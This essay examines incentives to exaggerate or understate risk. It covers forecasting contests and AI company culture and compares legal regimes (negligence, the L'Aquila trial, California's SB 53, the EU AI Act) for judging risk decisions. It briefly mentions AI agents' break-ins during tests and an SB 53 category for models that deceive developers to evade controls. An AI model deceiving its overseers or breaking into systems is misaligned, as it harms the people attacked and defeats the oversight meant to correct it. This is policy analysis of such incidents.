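A single prize for the best forecaster rewards exaggeration, even though it seems to hold people accountable purely for outcomes. Suppose 100 people forecast whether each of ten product launches will cause serious harm, and the true chance is 1% each time. If everybody says 1%, they tie, and each has a 1% chance of the prize. If one person says 0% throughout while the others say 1%, that person has about a 90% chance of winning, because they beat everyone else unless a launch causes serious harm. Someone who says 2% throughout would have about a 10% chance, because they would win if any launch did.

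Both exaggerations have a worse expected Brier score than honesty but make winning far more likely. With enough competitors, the honest forecaster almost never wins. The incentive to exaggerate gets stronger as others respond to it. Once many people say 0%, they share the prize in contests where no launch does harm. If exactly one of the ten launches does harm, whoever said 10%, ten times the true probability, gets the best score among people who gave every launch the same probability.

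An organiser can avoid this by paying each person according to their own score, whatever the others do. Public attention is harder to fix. It goes to whoever predicted the last disaster, so a commentator with no reputation to lose may find a bold forecast worth the risk.

### Motives inside AI companies

People at an AI company who delay a product over a possible risk face immediate blame from colleagues who have been working toward the launch. If they release it and it causes harm, blame may come years later, if at all, and may be shared with other companies whose models contributed. Companies that want to avoid blame will therefore understate the risks of their own products.

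The most direct evidence from 2026 comes from David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned after three and a half years at the company. In an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He complained that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

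Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's habit of releasing models, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable. He gave the attack on Hugging Face as an example (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (quoted in Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026).

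OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It could also point to GPT-6.1 Astra, whose launch it had called off in September because of test results. So safety concerns can stop a launch at OpenAI, at least when tests clearly show the problem. Robinson's complaint, as these reports describe it, is about haste and culture, not falsified risk estimates, though people in a hurry can miss a danger without meaning to hide it.

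Resignations are an imperfect guide to a company's culture. Robinson gave up a senior job to speak, which is a reason to take him seriously, but staff who think their employer is careful rarely write essays about it, so the public hears mostly from the dissatisfied. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week in February, including that of a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, and noted that their exact reasons varied. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Nobody has reported a connection with Robinson's departure, but such dismissals may make other employees more cautious about what they say, even if the company had good grounds.

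OpenAI also moved its safety team into its research organisation in 2026. According to The Next Web, the company's reasoning is that safety staff can influence a model from the start, not only at a final check before launch. Critics say a team inside research is less independent and has less power to delay a product. Both could be right. An early warning costs the company less than a cancelled launch, which lowers F. But if the safety team's managers are also responsible for the model's progress, they have more reason to resent a warning, which raises F.

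Other critics accuse AI companies of overstating the danger. A company that calls its technology dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may attract customers and investors. The company may also hope for regulations that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. In October 2023, the AI researcher Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. If these critics are right, a company benefits even from a false alarm, so F is negative in the model and the company gains by warning however small the risk is.

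Both charges can be true because they usually concern different statements. A company could exaggerate what AI in general will do in ten years and also play down what its current model might do next month. Critics can judge a warning by what it costs the company. A speech about the distant future costs almost nothing, while cancelling a launch gives up revenue and is therefore harder to dismiss as marketing, although the company may have given up little if the model was unlikely to sell well.

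A motive to mislead affects how much we can learn from a statement, even though it doesn't show that the statement is false. If an assessor warns only when the risk is above 50%, a warning is alarming, but we learn little from silence. Silence is very reassuring from an assessor who warns whenever the risk is above 0.1%, though that assessor's warnings are weak evidence of danger. By this reasoning, a company's admission that its own product is riskier than it had said deserves more weight than its reassurances.

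Critics can also compare what a company tells different audiences about the same thing. Anthropic's public statement about how much AI had sped up its research was less alarming than the one it gave METR, which fits the charge of understatement better than the charge of hype.

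## Rules that separate bad luck from bad judgement

Courts and safety agencies had to judge risky decisions long before AI companies published risk reports. Some court and agency rules are meant to hold people responsible only for what they could have known when they acted.

### Reasonable care

In most legal systems, people who cause harm must pay for it if they were negligent, meaning they took less care than a reasonable person in their position would have. The English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) concerned two men who lost the use of their legs in 1947 after spinal anaesthetics for minor operations. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, and the court found that some disinfectant had seeped in through cracks too small to see. Doctors did not generally know of this danger until 1951. By the time of the appeal, a competent anaesthetist would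 have guarded against it, but Lord Denning wrote that "we must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles", and the judges found no negligence.

The American judge Learned Hand gave the standard a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

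The probability has to be the one a reasonable person would have given beforehand. Hindsight inflates this estimate, as it seems to have done for the jurors in the drawbridge experiment.

Following industry practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for barges they lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug companies supplied radios at the time. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not excuse a weak safeguard just by showing that its competitors' were equally weak. But a court would then need another way to find out what was feasible, and most people with that knowledge work for AI companies.

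Negligence law protects careful people who are unlucky, at least when judges and jurors apply it properly. Its main gap is that nobody can sue until harm occurs. If 100 companies leave out the same worthwhile precaution, and each has a 1% chance of an accident, about one of them will end up in court, and the law does nothing about the others, which were just as careless.

### How directors decided

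Courts are more lenient toward company directors. Under the business judgment rule, judges in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, presume that directors acted on adequate information, in good faith and in the company's interest. Shareholders who sue over a bad decision have to overcome that presumption, and they can't do so just by proving a large loss. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over the bank's losses on risky mortgages. The shareholders pointed to public warning signs, but the judge said that failing to foresee the full extent of a business risk did not make the directors liable.

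The rule can also count against directors whose decision looks profitable. In 1980 the board of Trans Union agreed to sell the company for $55 a share, nearly 50% above the market price. The directors met for about two hours, heard a 20-minute presentation and did not read the agreement. Delaware's Supreme Court ruled in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) that they had been grossly negligent because they had not tried to find out what the company was worth.

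Directors must also make some effort to learn about dangers. After contaminated Blue Bell ice cream killed three people in 2015, a shareholder claimed that the company's board had no committee or regular procedure for monitoring food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead in 2019. An AI company's directors could face a similar claim if they never asked for reports on their models' safety.

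As a side effect of the *Van Gorkom* decision, boards began routinely paying investment banks for written opinions that a price was fair, and the banks often earned more if the sale went through. The year after the decision, Delaware let companies exempt their directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, and many did.

The reasons for this leniency apply poorly to public safety. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so they may want each board to take risks. Someone harmed by an AI system did not choose the risk, can't spread it and gets none of the profit.

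### Investigation without blame

A pilot who expects punishment for a mistake has a reason to hide it. Aviation authorities therefore keep the search for causes separate from the search for someone to blame. Under international rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent more accidents. In the United States, people suing for damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions as evidence, though they can use many of the facts it collects.

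The American system for reporting near misses grew out of a crash in December 1974, when an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and barely cleared the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Since 1976 pilots have been able to send confidential reports to NASA. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days usually escape a penalty, even if the regulator learns of it some other way, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

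This approach has limits too. Investigators know how the flight ended, so hindsight can affect them as much as anyone. They can also be slow, and they have no power to ground aircraft. The final report on the Boeing 737 MAX crash that killed 189 people in October 2018 came out a year later, after a second crash of the same model had killed 157.

No-blame investigation suits AI incidents that are small enough to leave survivors and records. The outsiders who studied the attack on Hugging Face did something similar, but OpenAI set the terms of their study, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena evidence.

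### The L'Aquila trial

The trial of seven Italian earthquake experts tested whether a court could judge a risk assessment fairly after a disaster. By early 2009, small tremors had been shaking the area around L'Aquila for months, and an amateur was alarming residents by predicting a large earthquake. According to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*, a commission of experts met on March 31 to advise the government. The seismologist Giulio Selvaggi later said that at the meeting he had shown a map that put L'Aquila in the highest hazard class. According to the minutes, another seismologist, Enzo Boschi, said a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but nobody could rule it out.

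Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, was far more reassuring. In a television interview recorded before the meeting but aired after it, he said scientists had told him there was "no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy". That was bad science, because it would take about a thousand tremors of magnitude 4.3 to release as much energy as one earthquake of magnitude 6.3.

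A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck on April 6 and killed 309 people. Prosecutors said that 29 of them had stayed indoors because of the reassurances. In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven experts of manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison.

Many early reports said that the court had punished scientists for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. One journalist who had written this soon corrected it in The Christian Science Monitor's *Revisiting the tragic Italian earthquake manslaughter verdict*, explaining that the experts were charged with playing down the danger. The judge, Marco Billi, made the same point in his written reasons, saying that "'Science' is not being put on trial" for failing to predict the earthquake (UPI, 2013). He faulted the commission for not properly assessing the risk and called its cautions "completely vague, generic and ineffective".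 Physics Today's *Judge explains verdict in L'Aquila earthquake trial* (2013) adds that he thought its members had ignored relevant studies and taken part in a "media operation" to calm the public. A wiretap released during the trial supported the second claim, since it suggested that the meeting was itself a "media move" (Rosen, 2014).

Billi was therefore judging a process by the standards of March 2009. But he had a case to judge only because the earthquake happened. If it had not, most people would probably have thought De Bernardinis had sensibly corrected an amateur's false alarm, even though his claim would have been just as wrong.

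The prosecution also had to prove that the reassurances caused deaths, which Science in the net's *The many errors on the L'Aquila earthquake* calls the crucial point. *Why the L’Aquila Case is NOT about Risk Communication* argues that the experts' message led people to act reasonably, because the short-term risk was too low to justify an evacuation. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the tremors had raised the chance of a large earthquake that week to 1 in 1,000. The actual earthquake killed 309 people in and around a town of about 70,000, or roughly 1 in 230. A typical resident's chance of dying in an earthquake that week would then have been about 1 in 230,000.

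Short of evacuating, a family could step outside for a few hours after a strong tremor with very little disruption. People in old stone houses had more reason to do so, because their risk was much higher than average. An official who said "the risk is small, but it is higher than usual" would have let families decide for themselves.

In November 2014 an appeals court acquitted six of the seven and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, holding him responsible for 13 of the 29 deaths. The scientists' lawyers had argued that their clients' opinions were correct and that they were not responsible for what he told the public. In November 2015 Italy's highest court confirmed the six acquittals (INGV, *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L’Aquila earthquake case*, 2015).

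The final result makes sense as a judgment of process. On the day of the meeting, "unlikely, but nobody can rule it out" was defensible and "no danger" was not. But the result took more than six years to reach, and the scientists faced prison for two of them. The seismologist Ian Main told Scientific American that fear of prosecution "would discourage giving honest opinion". Like doctors who order needless scans, experts may protect themselves by saying only that they can't rule anything out.

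### What AI rules make reviewable

The Italian courts had minutes and a recorded interview. A regulator who wants to judge an AI company by what it knew will also need documents from before the event. The table compares three current sets of rules.

| Rules | Written risk assessment before release | Incident reports | Penalty for false statements | Penalty for bad results alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
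| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish a summary | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million | None |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Full report to the EU's AI Office | Within 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Fines for misleading the regulator | None |
| White House Accord | Not required | Not required | None | None |

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires those developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. If a company redacts a published document, it must explain why and keep the full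 version for five years, so an investigator could later check what the company knew.

The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". An honest but careless mistake can therefore break the law, which is close to the negligence standard. Anthropic's February 2026 report, for example, overlooked the missing filters on its contractors' platforms. Anthropic seems to have believed what it wrote, so a court would have to decide whether a reasonable company would have checked those platforms first.

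SB 53 is weakest on near misses. Its reportable "critical safety incidents" include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as over 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face fits neither category. It might count under another, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to elicit it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late changes to the bill limited some categories to incidents that caused harm. Those changes removed some of the events that a regulator could have learned from with the least harm.

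The same changes cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, applies this limit to each violation and allows only the state's Attorney General to sue for the fine. If careful work costs a company $5 million and lowers its chance of a fine by 45 percentage points, the fine would have to be about $11 million to make the work worthwhile. An earlier version of the bill also required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to another California State Assembly analysis, but the enacted law does not.

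The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. Companies that sign it must normally send the AI Office a report before a model goes on sale, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. These conditions are especially useful to later critics because the company has to state them in advance.

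The EU's power to fine companies over these duties took effect on August 2, 2026, and its first big test may be the summer's break-ins by AI agents. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. As of December 6, no investigation had opened, and the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was studying the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion.

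Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and the Act exempts research. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers this. If the experts are right, European regulators can review what a company concluded about a model it sells but not how it ran a dangerous test beforehand. SB 53 is better in this respect because it explicitly covers internal use.

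The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, is a set of promises that creates no legal duties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control: the company's own monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board that receives their reports. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start".

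In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to hold the board committee's first compliance review by then, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract.

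The accord may still matter in court, because directors who ignore an auditor's warning will find it harder to argue that they acted in good faith on the information they had.

### Paperwork or strict liability

Rules that reward good procedure can produce a lot of paperwork without improving safety much, as the banks' fairness opinions suggest. SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company whose framework commits it to 50 named tests breaks the law if it runs only 48, while one that commits to "appropriate testing" might comply by running five. A thick file can also protect a careless company, because a judge may assume from it that somebody thought hard about the risk.

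Strict liability avoids this problem by making whoever causes the harm pay for it, however careful they were. English and American courts have long applied it to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. A court can order a quarry owner to pay for windows broken by blasting without deciding whether the owner was careless, so it matters much less if hindsight makes the damage look more foreseeable than it was.

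Strict liability also makes use of what the company knows. Suppose a $10 million precaution would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3% to 1%. Under strict liability, the precaution lowers the company's expected damages from $30 million to $10 million, so the company will buy it even if no regulator knows it exists. Under negligence, a company that skips the precaution pays only if a court later realises that it should have taken it. If the company thinks the chance of that is one in four, its expected damages are $7.5 million, so skipping the precaution is cheaper than spending $10 million on it.

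The argument fails for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If an accident would do $1 trillion of damage and the company is worth $100 billion, cutting the risk by two percentage points is worth $20 billion to society but only $2 billion to the company. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or collect damages. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company risked one too large to compensate. This would give companies a reason to care about the larger risk, but the court would have to estimate its probability, which brings back the problem strict liability was supposed to avoid.

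For catastrophes, there is no good substitute for reviewing the procedure beforehand. The paperwork objection is mainly a reason to test the claims in the documents, as the gap in Anthropic's filters showed. For smaller harms such as break-ins, strict liability looks better, because the damage is easier to measure and companies can afford to pay for it.

Strict liability could discourage companies from reporting their own incidents, but aviation shows that it can work alongside no-blame investigation. On most international flights, an airline must pay proven damages for a passenger's death up to about $200,000 whether or not it was at fault. It can avoid paying more than that by proving that it was not negligent. Investigators look for the cause without deciding who should pay. California's SB 53 gives people who report AI incidents a little protection by exempting their reports from public-records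 requests, but the exemption alone would not stop someone from suing over the incident.
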